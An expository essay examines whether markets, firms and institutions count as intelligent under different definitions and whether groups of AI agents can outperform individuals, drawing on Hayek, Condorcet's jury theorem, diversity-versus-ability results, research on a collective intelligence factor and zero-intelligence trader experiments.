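# Whether economies and institutions are intelligent, and whether a collective can improve its own intelligence

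## The two claims and the ideas behind them

Collective intelligence is the ability of a group to solve problems better than its members do alone. An ancient example comes from the cities of Sumer, in what is now southern Iraq, where scribes kept accounts of grain on clay tablets. A scribe could correctly record what entered and left a storehouse without knowing what the accounts did for the city's economy. Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) go further in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, writing of the scribe that the accounting system "was functionally more intelligent than he was".

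The scribe plausibly did not understand the wider effects of his work, but that does not show that the system was intelligent, since many things have effects that their operators do not understand. The scribe could also do much that the accounts could not, such as teach a child to write, haggle over a goat or notice that a visitor was lying. Whether he or the system was more intelligent depends on which abilities are compared.

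Evans and his co-authors, all members of a Google research team called Paradigms of Intelligence, defend two distinct claims. The first, about human society, is that economies and institutions are intelligent in a way that individuals are not. The second, about AI, is that a system improves itself by building societies or institutions, whether inside one model or among many. They connect the two by arguing that if intelligence is inherently social, more powerful AI will come from richer social systems and not from a single colossal machine.

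Either claim could be true without the other. Markets might be intelligent because their members know different things, while a thousand copies of one AI system might gain nothing from talking to each other because they all know the same things and make the same mistakes. Or a team of AI systems might solve problems that none of them could solve alone, even if no economy is intelligent.

### Economies, institutions and AI agents

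An economy consists of people, firms or programs that produce and exchange things, and prices coordinate much of this activity. A market is an arrangement in which buyers and sellers trade a good, in one place or through many intermediaries, and the price tends to rise as the good gets scarcer. A firm is an organisation that hires workers, owns equipment and sells what it makes. Its managers tell workers what to do, whereas nobody in a market has to take orders from anybody else. Firms still rely on markets for whatever they do not make themselves. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (Hayek, 1945) gives the example of a large factory that needs tiles for its roof and stationery for its forms, and counts on being able to buy both.

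An institution is a lasting set of rules and roles that turns individual actions into collective outcomes. Evans and colleagues point out that a courtroom works because "judge", "attorney" and "jury" are well-defined roles, whoever fills them. By this definition, firms are institutions, and so are markets, which have rules about contracts and payment. The definition does not require an institution as a whole to have any purposes. An institution may or may not be a group agent, which is a group organised so that it holds beliefs and aims of its own and acts on them.

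On the AI side, the basic object is the language model, a program with a very large number of adjustable numerical settings. Its developers tune these settings until the program predicts well how a text continues. Because the texts are mostly human writing, Evans and colleagues see a language model as already a product of social life. In their view, it continues what the psychologist Michael Tomasello calls the cultural ratchet, in which knowledge accumulates over generations without anyone having to work it all out again.

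Developers then usually train the model further by reinforcement learning. The system tries things, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the behaviour that earned more. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a small game. In each round someone tosses two coins, and the player guesses how many will land heads. A right guess wins both coins. With fair coins the best guess is always one head, which comes up half of the time. If the coins are heavily biased, a player who learns from the rewards will move to a different guess without being told about the bias. Developers can similarly reward a language model for correct answers to mathematics problems, and the model gets better at writing out intermediate reasoning before it answers.

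An AI agent is a language model set up to complete tasks using tools, such as a web browser or a code editor. An agent can start copies of itself, give each copy part of a task and combine the results. An AI "society" can therefore be an actual group of agents, though that does not mean the group works well.

### Where the claims come from

Hayek's 1945 essay described the price system as a way of using knowledge that no single mind possesses. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), the mathematician Irving John Good imagined a single machine clever enough to design better machines, and called the expected result an "intelligence explosion". Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, presented a mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986) as a society of many small processes, none of them intelligent by itself.

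The revival of 2025 and 2026 draws on all of this. Agüera y Arcas's essay with Evans and Bratton takes from his 2025 book, *What Is Intelligence?*, the idea that intelligence explosions have happened before, each time through a new form of social organisation. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list large collectives of AI agents as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, an intellect that far exceeds humans in nearly every domain. The other routes are larger systems of the present kind, new technical paradigms, and AI that improves AI, and they say that all four may run in parallel. Evans and colleagues are much more confident, calling the picture of a single ascending mind "almost certainly wrong". They would need reasons to think that the other routes fail to be that sure, and an argument from the history of human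 societies does not provide them.

### Three meanings of "intelligent"

Much of the disagreement over both claims exists because people use the word "intelligent" in at least three ways.

The first is performance over many tasks. Legg and Hutter collected more than 70 definitions of intelligence, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and settled on this one: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." They define an agent as anything that receives information and chooses actions, whether a program or a person pressing buttons. Their measure of intelligence covers every environment that a computer could in principle simulate, including guessing coin tosses and playing chess. In each one, the agent acts, observes what happens and collects rewards that can never total more than one. The agent's score there is the total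 reward it can expect on average. They add up these scores, giving more weight to simpler environments. Each extra bit in the shortest program that describes an environment halves that environment's weight.

The weighting is based on Occam's razor, the rule that one should prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Someone who continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10 has applied it. A more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58 as the next, but that answer would be marked wrong on any intelligence test. Legg and Hutter want their measure to favour agents that follow this rule, on average, even if the simple guess is sometimes wrong.

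A system that excels at only one task scores low on this measure. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, for example, scores very low because chess is a single environment with a fairly long description, and the machine can do nothing in any other. A crude program that only keeps a table of which action has led to reward after which observation would score higher. These comparisons are theoretical, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that describes something. The measure is a definition, and a practical test has to approximate it.

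The measure ignores what goes on inside the agent, which is what matters most for the claim about institutions. Legg and Hutter accept that even a machine that finds all its answers in a gigantic look-up table, an example from the philosopher Ned Block, is intelligent by their definition if it does well in enough environments. So an agent made of people can qualify just as one made of neurons can. But anyone who applies the measure must first decide where the agent begins and ends, how it acts and what counts as its reward. For a firm there are plausible answers, since it acts through contracts and sales, and profit is a fair stand-in for reward. It is hard to think of answers for a whole economy that are not arbitrary.

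In a looser sense, people call a system intelligent if it processes information, meaning that it takes in facts, condenses or transforms them, and passes on a result that somebody can act on. Hayek describes prices this way, as "a system of telecommunications". Markets and the grain accounts qualify, but so do thermostats and spreadsheets. Legg and Hutter raise a similar doubt about a psychologist's 1921 definition, "the capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed", under which a library might count as intelligent. They reply that the knowledge must be usable for some purpose, which again defines intelligence by performance.

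Other writers have in mind a unified agent with aims. Evans and colleagues come close to this when they write that a corporation or a state has legal standing as a single party and acts with a collective agency that no member fully controls. A unified agent must have aims of its own, whereas the goals involved in performance come from outside, through the rewards. A market does badly by this standard. Hayek writes that "the whole acts as one market", but on his account the ends belong to separate individuals, and only they know how much each end matters. Agency also does not guarantee performance, since a dog pursues its aims single-mindedly but cannot keep grain accounts.

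Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024), in *Unsocial Intelligence*, give reasons to doubt that research could settle which meaning of intelligence is right. They argue that intelligence is what philosophers call a thick concept, meaning that anyone who applies the word both describes a thing and evaluates it. Definitions therefore differ where people value different things. One of their examples is OpenAI's charter, which defines artificial general intelligence as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Firms would do well by that definition, since they exist to do such work. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute measure, free of bias towards any species or culture, but they admit that how to weigh performance in different areas is a fundamental problem. Their own weighting by simplicity is well argued, but it is still a choice. It can be sensible to ask whether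 an economy is intelligent, but a yes or no is of little use without the definition behind it.

Consciousness is a separate matter, because a system might perform well, process information and pursue aims without having any experience. *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (Schwitzgebel, 2015) argues that anyone who takes minds to be wholly material should expect the United States to have experiences of its own. This argument works even if the group entity is only "rather dumb".

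### The three meanings applied to one firm

Suppose a company carries grain with forty ships and nine hundred employees. No employee could keep forty ships crewed, insured, loaded and on schedule at the same time, as the company does. So the company has collective intelligence in the freight business, even in the strict sense that it does better than its best member. Whether this holds over a wide range of tasks is less clear. If the company can pass any problem to the employee who is best at it, it should roughly match its best member on most tasks and do better on jobs too big for one person. If its procedures only allow it to deal with freight, it looks more like Deep Blue. Legg and Hutter's measure raises a further difficulty because it gives the most weight to the simplest environments. A single competent person probably collects nearly all the reward in those, so nine hundred people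 can add very little to the score.

If intelligence means processing information, the company is intelligent, because it takes in cargo offers, weather reports and port fees and uses them to set routes and prices. But its accounting software also meets this definition, so we learn almost nothing about the company by calling it intelligent in this sense.

Whether the company is a unified agent depends on how it makes decisions. If the board resolves to give up coal and carry only grain, the directors who voted against the plan help carry it out, and the company keeps to it after half the board has retired, it makes sense to say that the aim is the company's own. If the company is little more than a name under which forty captains trade on their own account, the only aims are the captains'. Both versions might move the same tonnage at the same profit. Someone who judges by results would then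 rate them equally intelligent, even though only the first is a unified agent.

The claim about AI depends just as much on which meaning of intelligence is used. If intelligence means information processing, an agent that starts a thousand copies of itself has improved itself almost by definition, because it processes more information from that moment on, even if the copies achieve nothing. If intelligence means unified agency, the agent may have made itself worse, since a single agent with a clear aim can become a group that lacks one. If intelligence means performance, the claim is worth testing because it could be false. For it to be true, the agent and its copies together would have to do better over a range of tasks than the agent did alone.

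## How the intelligence of a group can be measured

Judging how well a group performs requires a comparison, usually with its own members working alone. The conclusion depends a great deal on whether the group has to beat the average member or the best one.

### The weak test and the strict test

Suppose that n people attempt a task separately and earn the scores f₁ to fₙ, then attempt it together and earn the score G. The group passes the weak test if it does better than its average member:

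G > (f₁ + f₂ + … + fₙ) / n

It passes the strict test if it does better than its best member:

G > max(f₁, f₂, …, fₙ)

*Superminds Test* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the strict test to a social network of AI agents and adds the condition that the group must succeed without a predefined hierarchy or protocol. This condition suits a study of whether collective intelligence arises spontaneously, but it would exclude courts and firms, which work through protocols.

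The weak test is very easy to pass, so passing it is little evidence of a group's intelligence. Say three people guess the weight of a 100-kilogram sack of grain, and their guesses are 98, 110 and 125 kilograms. The average guess is 111, which is off by 11. The individual errors are 2, 10 and 25, which average a little over 12, so the group beats its average member and passes the weak test. It fails the strict test because its best member, who guessed 98, was off by only 2. If we square the errors, the squared error of the average guess always equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their guesses. Any group that averages its guesses will then pass the weak test unless all the guesses are identical.

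The strict test is more informative, but the best member's score may be due to luck. If a hundred people each predict five coin tosses, about three of them will get all five right, and no group can beat a perfect score. A fair test therefore picks the best member in advance, from earlier results. Another problem is that groups have more resources. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (Pilgrim, Mann and Biro, 2025) attributes the advantage of collectives to having more sensory information, memory, processing capacity and ways to act. Five people who work for an hour use five hours of labour, and the best of them might have done just as well with five hours alone. The same problem arises with groups of AI agents, which use more computation than one agent does.

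Researchers can rarely apply either test to an economy. Li and colleagues note that their definition requires measuring individual and group performance on the same scale. No one working alone can supply a city with bread, so an economy that does passes the strict test, but so do two people who carry a piano that neither could lift. It is also unclear what "alone" would mean for a baker who buys flour, electricity and ovens from other people. Much of what an economy does, such as determining how much bread and how much cake to bake, has no known right answer to score it against. Forecasts are an exception. If a market trades a contract that pays out when a particular candidate wins an election, the price serves as a forecast that researchers can compare with those of individual traders.

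### The arithmetic of pooling

The simplest way to get an answer from a group is to let the members vote or to average their estimates, with no discussion. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, worked out in 1785 when voting helps. Suppose the voters choose between two options, each voter is right with the same probability, and their mistakes are independent. If that probability is above one half, a majority is more likely to be right than a single voter, and it becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows.

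If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.432. The majority is therefore right about 65% of the time. With eleven such voters the figure is about 75%, and with 101 it is about 98%. These groups pass the strict test comfortably, because their best member is right only 60% of the time. But if one of the 101 voters were an expert who is right 99% of the time, the group would do better to follow her than to take a vote. The theorem also works in reverse, so if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 101 is right about 2% of the time.

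Independence matters just as much. If all 101 voters follow one newspaper's recommendation, and the newspaper is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time.

Real groups mostly fall somewhere between these extremes, and for averaged estimates there is a formula that covers the whole range. Let n judges estimate a quantity. Each judge's error is zero on average and has variance σ², and the errors of any two judges have correlation r. To get the variance of the average, add up the n variances and the n(n − 1) covariances, each equal to rσ², and divide by n²:

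variance of the average = (nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ²) / n² = σ² × (r + (1 − r)/n)

Each judge's error can be treated as the sum of a shared part, with variance rσ², and a private part, with variance (1 − r)σ². Averaging more judges shrinks the private part towards zero but leaves the shared part unchanged. At r = 0.3, the average of a thousand judges has an error variance about 0.3007 times that of one judge, so it is about as accurate as the average of 1/0.3007, or 3.3, independent judges. The table gives the equivalent number of independent judges for other group sizes and correlations.

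| Correlation between errors | 10 judges | 100 judges | 1,000 judges |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

No group's average, however large the group, can be more accurate than the average of 1/r independent judges. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Collective Intelligence* reports more generally that performance usually improves quickly with group size and then levels off, and that it matters that individuals can get information at least partly independently. The figures in the table are still optimistic, because they leave out any tendency to guess too high or too low. If everyone guesses 10 kilograms too high, the average will also be 10 kilograms too high.

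A group can therefore gain more by adding a less accurate judge than a more accurate one. Suppose a judge with error variance 1 can average her estimate with that of one of two colleagues. The first is equally accurate, but his errors correlate with hers at 0.9. The second has error variance 1.5, but his errors are uncorrelated with hers. The average has error variance 0.95 with the first colleague and 0.625 with the second.

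### Whether diversity beats ability

Lu Hong and Scott Page made a much stronger claim of this kind in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers* (2004). They consider a problem with a finite list of possible solutions, one of which is best. A problem solver starts from some solution and moves to better ones until it gets stuck. In a group, another member then carries on from there, and this continues until nobody can improve the result. Hong and Page assume that no solver always reaches the best solution alone, that one type of solver does better on average than any other, and that at every solution except the best, some type can find an improvement.

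They then prove that a group of solvers drawn at random from a large enough pool will do better than an equally large group of the pool's top performers. A very large pool contains so many copies of the single best type that the top performers are all identical and get stuck in the same places. A large random group contains every type, so someone can always make progress until the group reaches the best solution.

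The mathematician Abigail Thompson objected in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014) that the theorem is trivial once one sees how the proof works. The proof compares a "high-ability" group that is in effect one person, who is assumed to get stuck sometimes, with a group that is assumed never to get stuck. Her objection seems right. A company can't use the theorem to decide whether to prefer ten varied applicants to the ten strongest, since the ten strongest don't all think identically.

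Hong and Page also ran a simulation, which is harder to dismiss. They placed 2,000 random values between 0 and 100 around a ring. Each solver had three different step lengths between 1 and 12. It checked the values that many places ahead and moved whenever it found a higher one. Groups of ten random solvers reached values about two points higher, on average, than groups of the ten best. Thompson attributed this to randomness rather than diversity. Daniel Singer defended the original reading in *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* (2019), and some arithmetic supports him. Choosing solvers at random makes a group varied, since ten random solvers have, on average, about eleven of the twelve possible step lengths between them, whereas the best solvers tend to share the same few.

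A more serious limitation is that the ring's values are unrelated to one another, so success on one ring does little to predict success on the next, and the "best" solvers are hardly experts in the ordinary sense. Patrick Grim, Singer and colleagues varied the randomness of the values in *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities* (2019). They found that whether diversity beats ability depends on how random the landscape is, and that groups of the best solvers can win on smoother landscapes, where skill carries over. They advise against reading the original result too broadly.

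### Facts that only one member holds

In Hong and Page's relay, each solver's progress passes to the next without loss, but people lose a lot of information when they talk to each other. Psychologists study this loss with a design called the hidden profile, which Garold Stasser and William Titus introduced in 1985. The experimenter splits the facts among a group's members so that each person's share favours the wrong option, while all the facts together favour the right one.

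Suppose three managers of a grain company have to choose between a northern and a southern port. The southern port has three advantages, all known to all three managers. The northern port has six, but each manager knows only two, neither of which the others know. So each manager counts three points for the south and two for the north, and prefers the south. If they pooled what they know, they would count six for the north and three for the south. Without discussion, they would vote unanimously for the wrong port, so they need to talk to choose correctly.

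In practice, group discussion often fails to bring together what the members know. *When Do Institutions Beat Intelligence?* (Han, 2026) summarises research covering 65 studies, in which groups discussed shared facts substantially more than facts that only one member held. Groups with a hidden profile, where finding the right answer depends on combining facts held by different members, were also far less likely to find it than groups whose members all had complete information. The groups with complete information often did find the answer, so the problems were not too hard for the people involved.

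Chance alone explains part of this. If each manager has a 50% chance of mentioning any fact she knows, a fact that all three know has an 87.5% chance of coming up, while a fact that only one knows has a 50% chance. The managers also arrive preferring the south, and people who favour different options may weigh the same evidence differently. As a partial remedy, Han points to other research finding that groups coordinate better when members know who has access to which expertise. A manager who knows that her colleague has spent years in the north can ask him about the port there.

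Hidden profiles are designed to be difficult, and many real decisions do not have this structure. But they are a case where a group has the most to gain from working together, because no member could work out the right answer alone. A group that cannot solve them misses some of its best chances to pass the strict test.

### A general factor of group performance

If groups differ in how well they bring out what their members know, some groups might be better than others at almost everything. Psychologists have long known that individuals who do well on one mental task tend to do well on others. A single underlying score, called the general factor or g, typically accounts for 30 to 50% of the variation in results. Woolley, Chabris and colleagues (2010), in *Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups*, looked for a similar factor, which they called c, in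 groups.

"Evidence for a Collective Intelligence Factor in the Performance of Human Groups" reports two studies with 699 people. In Study 1, 40 groups of three people worked together for up to five hours. The groups solved visual puzzles, brainstormed, made a moral judgment, planned a shopping trip with a shared car, and typed a difficult text together. They then played checkers against a computer, to test whether the earlier results could predict performance on a new task. In Study 2, 152 groups of two to five people did a broader set of tasks, followed by an architectural design problem.

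Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on the others, with an average correlation of 0.28 in Study 1. The first factor accounted for 43% of the variance in Study 1 and 44% in Study 2, and the next factor for only 18% and 20%. These percentages are less impressive than they sound, because with five tasks the first factor would account for 20% even if the tasks were completely unrelated. The threshold in the paper's check for chance findings is about 28%. The 43% mostly restates the modest correlation, since an average correlation of 0.28 would be expected to produce about (1 + 4 × 0.28)/5, or 42%. A stricter method, which counts only the variance that the tasks share, gave 31% and 35%.

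The c score predicted the checkers results, with a correlation of 0.52. The correlation for the members' average intelligence was 0.18, which was not statistically significant. Across both studies, c correlated only weakly with the members' average intelligence (0.15) and with that of the most intelligent member (0.19). It correlated more strongly with the members' social sensitivity (0.26), which the researchers measured by asking them to judge what someone is feeling from a photograph of the eyes. Groups in which a few people did most of the talking scored lower. The correlation between c and the unevenness of speaking turns was −0.41, although only some of the groups wore the badges that recorded this. The proportion of women also correlated with c (0.23), largely because the women in the sample scored higher on social sensitivity.

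None of this is a strict test, because the c score ranks groups against other groups, as an IQ score ranks people against other people. A group could have the highest c in the sample and still do worse than its best member would have done alone.

### The dispute over the factor

Barlow and Dennis (2016), in *Not As Smart As We Think*, found no general factor of collective intelligence, or c, in groups that communicated by text. Their LSE Business Review article, *'Collective intelligence' is not necessarily present in virtual groups* (2017), gives the details. The 324 participants formed 86 groups and worked on four tasks over Gmail chat. The average correlation between tasks was −0.05, so a group's success on one task did not predict its success on another. When 91 people did the tasks alone, a general factor did appear, and it correlated at 0.318 with a standard intelligence test, so the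 tasks were not obviously at fault. Barlow and Dennis concluded that c is an ability to work well face to face, which does not carry over to other media.

That explanation fits badly with *Reading the Mind in the Eyes or Reading between the Lines?* (Engel, Woolley and colleagues, 2014), which found that social sensitivity predicted c equally well online and in person. The first factor accounted for 49% of the variance in the 32 groups that could speak and 41% in the 36 groups that used text chat. Perhaps the choice of tasks matters more than the medium. *High-performing teams* (Rowe, Hattie and Munro, 2024) cites a review that found a single factor for well-structured tasks, such as logic puzzles, and several factors for open-ended tasks that involve creativity, planning or conflict. Barlow and Dennis's four tasks were brainstorming, choosing among alternatives, negotiating, and a task that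 combined all three.

*The Structure of Group Task Performance* (Credé and Howardson, 2017) reanalysed data from six earlier samples, which covered 487 groups. The general factor, c, explained little of the variance on many of the tasks. In the first study by Woolley and colleagues, for example, c correlated at 0.86 with visual puzzles but only at 0.38 with brainstorming, so it explained 74% of the variance in the first task and 14% in the second, even though both were used to calculate c. Credé and Howardson also suspected that two statistical artefacts had inflated the correlations between tasks. Groups that do not try will do badly on everything, which makes the tasks look related. The same people also do every task, so their individual abilities affect all of their group's scores.

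In *Measuring Collective Intelligence in Groups*, Woolley, Kim and Malone (2018) replied that Credé and Howardson had misread the evidence on how strongly the factor relates to the tasks, and that the data do not support the suspicion about artefacts. Riedl, Kim and colleagues (2021) gave a larger reply in *Quantifying collective intelligence in human groups*, which combined 22 studies with 5,279 people in 1,356 groups and reported strong support for a general factor. The average correlation between tasks was 0.27 and the factor accounted for 44% of the variance, almost the same as in 2010. How the members worked together predicted c best, followed by their individual skill and then the composition of the group. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Collective Intelligence Can Be Predicted and Quantified, New Study Finds* (2021), measures of how members worked together were about twice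 as important as skill, and the researchers found few differences between online and face-to-face groups.

Rowe, Hattie and Munro criticise this reply because all 22 of its studies were the researchers' own and only about half had been published. It left out other people's tests of collective intelligence, most of which contradict its conclusions. *g versus c* (Rowe, Hattie and Hester, 2021) included outside work, but only seven of the 19 samples it found were independent of Woolley and her co-authors. Every independent attempt to reproduce the factor failed partly or completely, while every attempt by the original team and its collaborators succeeded. This split is worrying, but it could have arisen without anyone doing anything wrong, since the original team mostly used its own set of tasks and others often did not.

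Researchers also disagree about how much c adds to the intelligence of the members. Rowe, Hattie and Hester found that c correlated at 0.26 with performance on separate tasks, across 857 groups, while the members' average IQ correlated at only 0.06. However, the IQ figure comes from just 366 groups, and three earlier meta-analyses had put the same correlation at about 0.28. About 80% of the studies were also too small to detect the effects reliably. Timothy Bates and Shivani Gupta, whose samples are among the independent ones, found that average member IQ accounted for around 80% of the differences in group IQ. *A recipe for dyadic collective intelligence for well-structured tasks* (2025) reports that in their data c had no significant relationship with social sensitivity, turn-taking or the proportion of women.

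Later studies have also complicated the idea of a single factor. Rowe, Hattie and Munro found that two factors fitted better than one, but they tested only 29 groups of students, a small sample for this question. Kommol, Riedl and Woolley (2025), in *The Structure of Collective Intelligence*, went back to the 22 studies and now favour a hierarchical model with three factors: collective memory, attention and reasoning. It seems fairly safe to say that some small groups do consistently better than others on well-structured laboratory tasks. It is much less clear that one number captures this advantage, that the advantage extends to open-ended work, or that it reflects more than the members' individual abilities.

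### From small groups to firms and economies

The groups in this research usually had two to six members and worked together for an hour or two. From them we can most naturally infer how similar teams inside a firm might perform, such as the three managers choosing a port. Even for such teams, a c score would help predict which of several will do better, but would not show that any of them beats its best member.

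It makes no sense to ask whether the nine hundred employees of a firm take equal turns speaking, because they do not hold one conversation. Much of what they achieve together depends on written records, specialised jobs and managers who can give orders, which small-group experiments mostly leave out. Specialisation also makes a general factor less likely, since a company that gets better at shipping grain may get worse at other tasks.

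One can still apply the strict test to a firm on particular tasks. Each month for a few years, the grain company could ask every employee for a private forecast of the next month's freight rates, and compare its official forecast with that of the employee who had the best record up to then. This would show whether the company forecasts freight rates better than its best forecaster. A claim about the company's general intelligence would require many more such comparisons, on quite different tasks.

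Even this is mostly impossible for an economy. Nobody can randomly assign people to a hundred economies and give each one the same set of puzzles, and the members of an economy share no task on which they could be compared. The arithmetic of correlated errors does apply at any scale, so a million traders who all rely on the same faulty report may judge no better than a handful of independent people. In the hidden-profile experiments, the managers failed because someone who knew a decisive fact had to bring it up in a meeting and get the others to take it seriously. An economy of millions can't hold such a meeting, so if it uses facts that only one person knows, it must do so by other means.

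## Markets as processors of dispersed knowledge

In a market, people can respond to a fact without being told it or persuaded that it matters. A miller who expects a poor harvest buys grain early, the extra demand raises the price, and other millers use less grain without learning why it rose. Hayek based his case for markets on this mechanism, and it remains the main basis for arguing that an economy can do things no single mind can.

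### The dispute over planning

Hayek was joining an argument about whether a state could run an economy without markets. Ludwig von Mises had started it with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). If a state owns every steel mill, quarry and railway, nobody buys or sells them, so they have no market price. The state's engineers know how to build a bridge from steel and how to build one from stone, but they can't tell which bridge uses up less of what people want for other purposes.

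Oskar Lange, a Polish economist, replied to Mises in 1936 that the state could set prices itself. A planning board would announce a price for steel and tell managers to choose the cheapest methods at that price. It would raise the price if steel ran short and lower it if steel piled up. Lange thought this trial and error would lead to the same prices as a market.

Lange went further in *The Computer and the Market*, published posthumously in 1967. He wrote that planners with a computer could solve the equations in less than a second, and called the market "a computing device of the pre-electronic age". He granted that some economic problems might be too complex for any computer, and that planners would then have to use markets.

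### Hayek's argument

Hayek's objection concerns the numbers that have to go into the equations. His argument runs roughly as follows.

1. No one has all the knowledge needed to use resources well. Each person has a piece of it, and the pieces are incomplete and often contradict each other.
2. Much of this knowledge concerns particular circumstances of time and place. A shipper knows which steamer is about to leave half empty. Statistics leave such facts out, because they lump together items that differ in location and quality.
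3. Circumstances keep changing, and economic problems arise only because they do.
4. The people who know the circumstances should therefore make the decisions, since a central board would hear too little and too late.
5. To fit their decisions to everyone else's, these people only need to know how scarce each thing has become compared with other things. They don't need to know why.
6. Prices give them this information.

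Hayek's example is tin that has become scarcer, either because someone has found a new use for it or because a source of supply has gone. He stresses that it makes no difference which. A few people know what happened and buy tin elsewhere, and the price goes up. Manufacturers who know nothing about the cause now use less tin. Some switch to substitutes, which then become more expensive, so the people who already used those substitutes use less of them too. Tens of thousands of people end up adjusting their use in the right direction without anyone ordering them to.

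The fifth step is probably the weakest. A manufacturer deciding whether to rebuild his factory to use aluminium would want to know why tin is scarce, because a strike may end next week but an exhausted mine will not reopen. Contracts for tin delivery next year help, since their price reflects what traders expect, but a single price still combines the effects of many causes.

The argument must also apply to Lange's proposal, in which a board sets prices. Hayek had argued in an earlier essay, from 1940, that such a board would have to wait for reports of shortages and set a price for every grade of every good in every place, whereas a buyer and a seller can agree on a new price as soon as they learn something. This seems right about speed and detail, but its strength depends on how quickly a board can collect and process reports, which has changed a great deal since 1940.

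### A market of eight people

A small example shows what a market has to achieve. Four buyers each want one sack of grain, which they value at 10, 8, 6 and 4. Four sellers can each supply one sack, at a cost of 3, 5, 7 and 9. A trade produces a gain equal to the buyer's value minus the seller's cost, and the price only determines how they split it.

The best outcome is two trades, in which the buyers who value a sack at 10 and 8 get the sacks that cost 3 and 5. The total gain is (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = 10. A third trade would reduce the gain, because the sack would cost 7 to supply and the next buyer values it at only 6. At any price between 6 and 7, only these two buyers and two sellers want to trade. At 5.50, three buyers would compete for two sacks and push the price up, and at 7.50, three sellers would compete for two buyers and push it down. Economists call a price at which supply matches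 demand an equilibrium price.

Anyone who could see all eight numbers would find this solution in a minute, but each person knows only one of them. Suppose they trade with whomever they happen to meet. The buyer at 6 meets the seller at 3, then the buyer at 10 meets the seller at 5, and then the buyer at 8 meets the seller at 7. The gains are 3, 5 and 1, a total of 9. Economists define a market's efficiency as the share of the possible gain that traders capture, so this disorderly market is 90% efficient.

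The total gain could have been much smaller. If the buyer at 4 trades with the seller at 3, the buyer at 6 with the seller at 5, and so on up the list, everyone trades but the total gain is only 4. If random pairs who can both still benefit trade one after another, the gain averages about 7.3. So in this example, voluntary trade between random pairs captures on average nearly three quarters of the possible gain, and the rest depends on who finds whom.

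Experiments with people support the same conclusion. *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency* (Gjerstad and Shachat, 2021) recounts that in the 1940s Edward Chamberlin had students meet at random and haggle. Prices were volatile, and the students captured only a fraction of the possible gains from trade. In 1962 Vernon Smith instead used a double auction, in which buyers and sellers publicly call out bids and asking prices, and a trade takes place whenever a bid meets an asking price. Prices quickly approached the equilibrium, and the students captured nearly all of the gains.

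### Traders that choose at random

Smith's students were trying to make money, so the markets might have succeeded because the students were clever. Sunder (2022), in *The Importance of Structural Rationality*, describes how he came to doubt this. Students in his course on program trading at Carnegie Mellon wrote programs to trade in a double auction, and wanted him to enter one too. He and Dhananjay Gode wrote a single line of code that picked a price at random from those that would not make a loss. A market of twelve copies of this program was about 99% efficient, virtually the same as a market of students. Gode and Sunder spent months searching for the bug they thought must have caused this. They found and fixed many bugs, but the result did not change.

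Ladley (2012), in *Zero intelligence in economics and finance*, describes an experiment published in 1993. Six buyers and six sellers traded under five patterns of supply and demand. In one version the traders were business students. In another they were programs that chose whole-number prices from 1 to 200 at random, even if the trade lost money. In a third, the programs chose at random only among prices that would not lose them money. Efficiency was close to 99% for the students and for the programs that could not make losses, and below 90% for the programs that could.

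Sunder explains the success by the rules of the auction, and a simple case shows how they work. A seller has one sack, which costs her nothing. One buyer values it at 10, and a large crowd of other buyers value it at some lower amount v. Everyone bids at random between zero and their own value, and the highest bid wins. With a large enough crowd, someone will bid almost exactly v. The buyer at 10 therefore loses whenever he bids below v, which happens with probability v/10, and the market then wastes 10 − v. The expected waste is

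v × (10 − v) / 10

This is largest at v = 5, where it equals 2.5, so the market captures at least 75% of the gain on average. It is smaller at the extremes because buyers with very low values almost never win, and buyers with values close to 10 waste little when they win.

Sunder reports the same lower limit of 75% for an auction in which bids are binding and the highest bid has priority. If sellers also name random prices and bidding lasts several rounds, the limit rises to 81%. Stopping after one round lowers it to 50%, because buyers and sellers often fail to agree on the first try. Without a price system, when the sack goes to a random person, the limit is zero. Sunder concludes that a certain kind of intelligence, the ability to extract these gains, "appears to be embedded in the rules and structure of markets".

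### What the random traders know

Gode and Sunder called their programs "zero-intelligence traders", which is somewhat misleading. To never make a loss, a program must take account of what the sack is worth to it and refuse every worse deal. Gode and Sunder treated this limit as part of the market's discipline, like a rule against spending money one does not have. Gjerstad and Shachat object that no market could impose it. The organisers don't know how much a buyer values a sack, so to enforce the limit they would have to question her and confiscate any cash above that amount. The limit is therefore part of the trader's own rational behaviour. *Is individual rationality essential to market price formation?* also finds that these programs are more rational than economists had believed.

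This objection seems correct, and it makes the experiment fit Hayek better. Each program has only one fact, its own value or cost. This is the kind of local knowledge Hayek had in mind, and efficiency falls when the programs trade without using it. So the rules bring together knowledge that the traders hold separately, and nobody has to understand the market as a whole.

*Zero is Not Enough* (Cliff and Bruten, 1997) showed that the average price among random traders can be far from the equilibrium when supply and demand are not symmetrical. Suppose that every seller has a cost of 50 and there are more sellers than buyers. Competition should drive the price down to 50. But random sellers who refuse to sell at a loss ask for anything between 50 and 200, so the average price stays above 50. Ladley reports that Cliff and Bruten got more realistic prices by adding a simple learning rule, with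 which each trader adjusts its profit margin after seeing other bids and trades.

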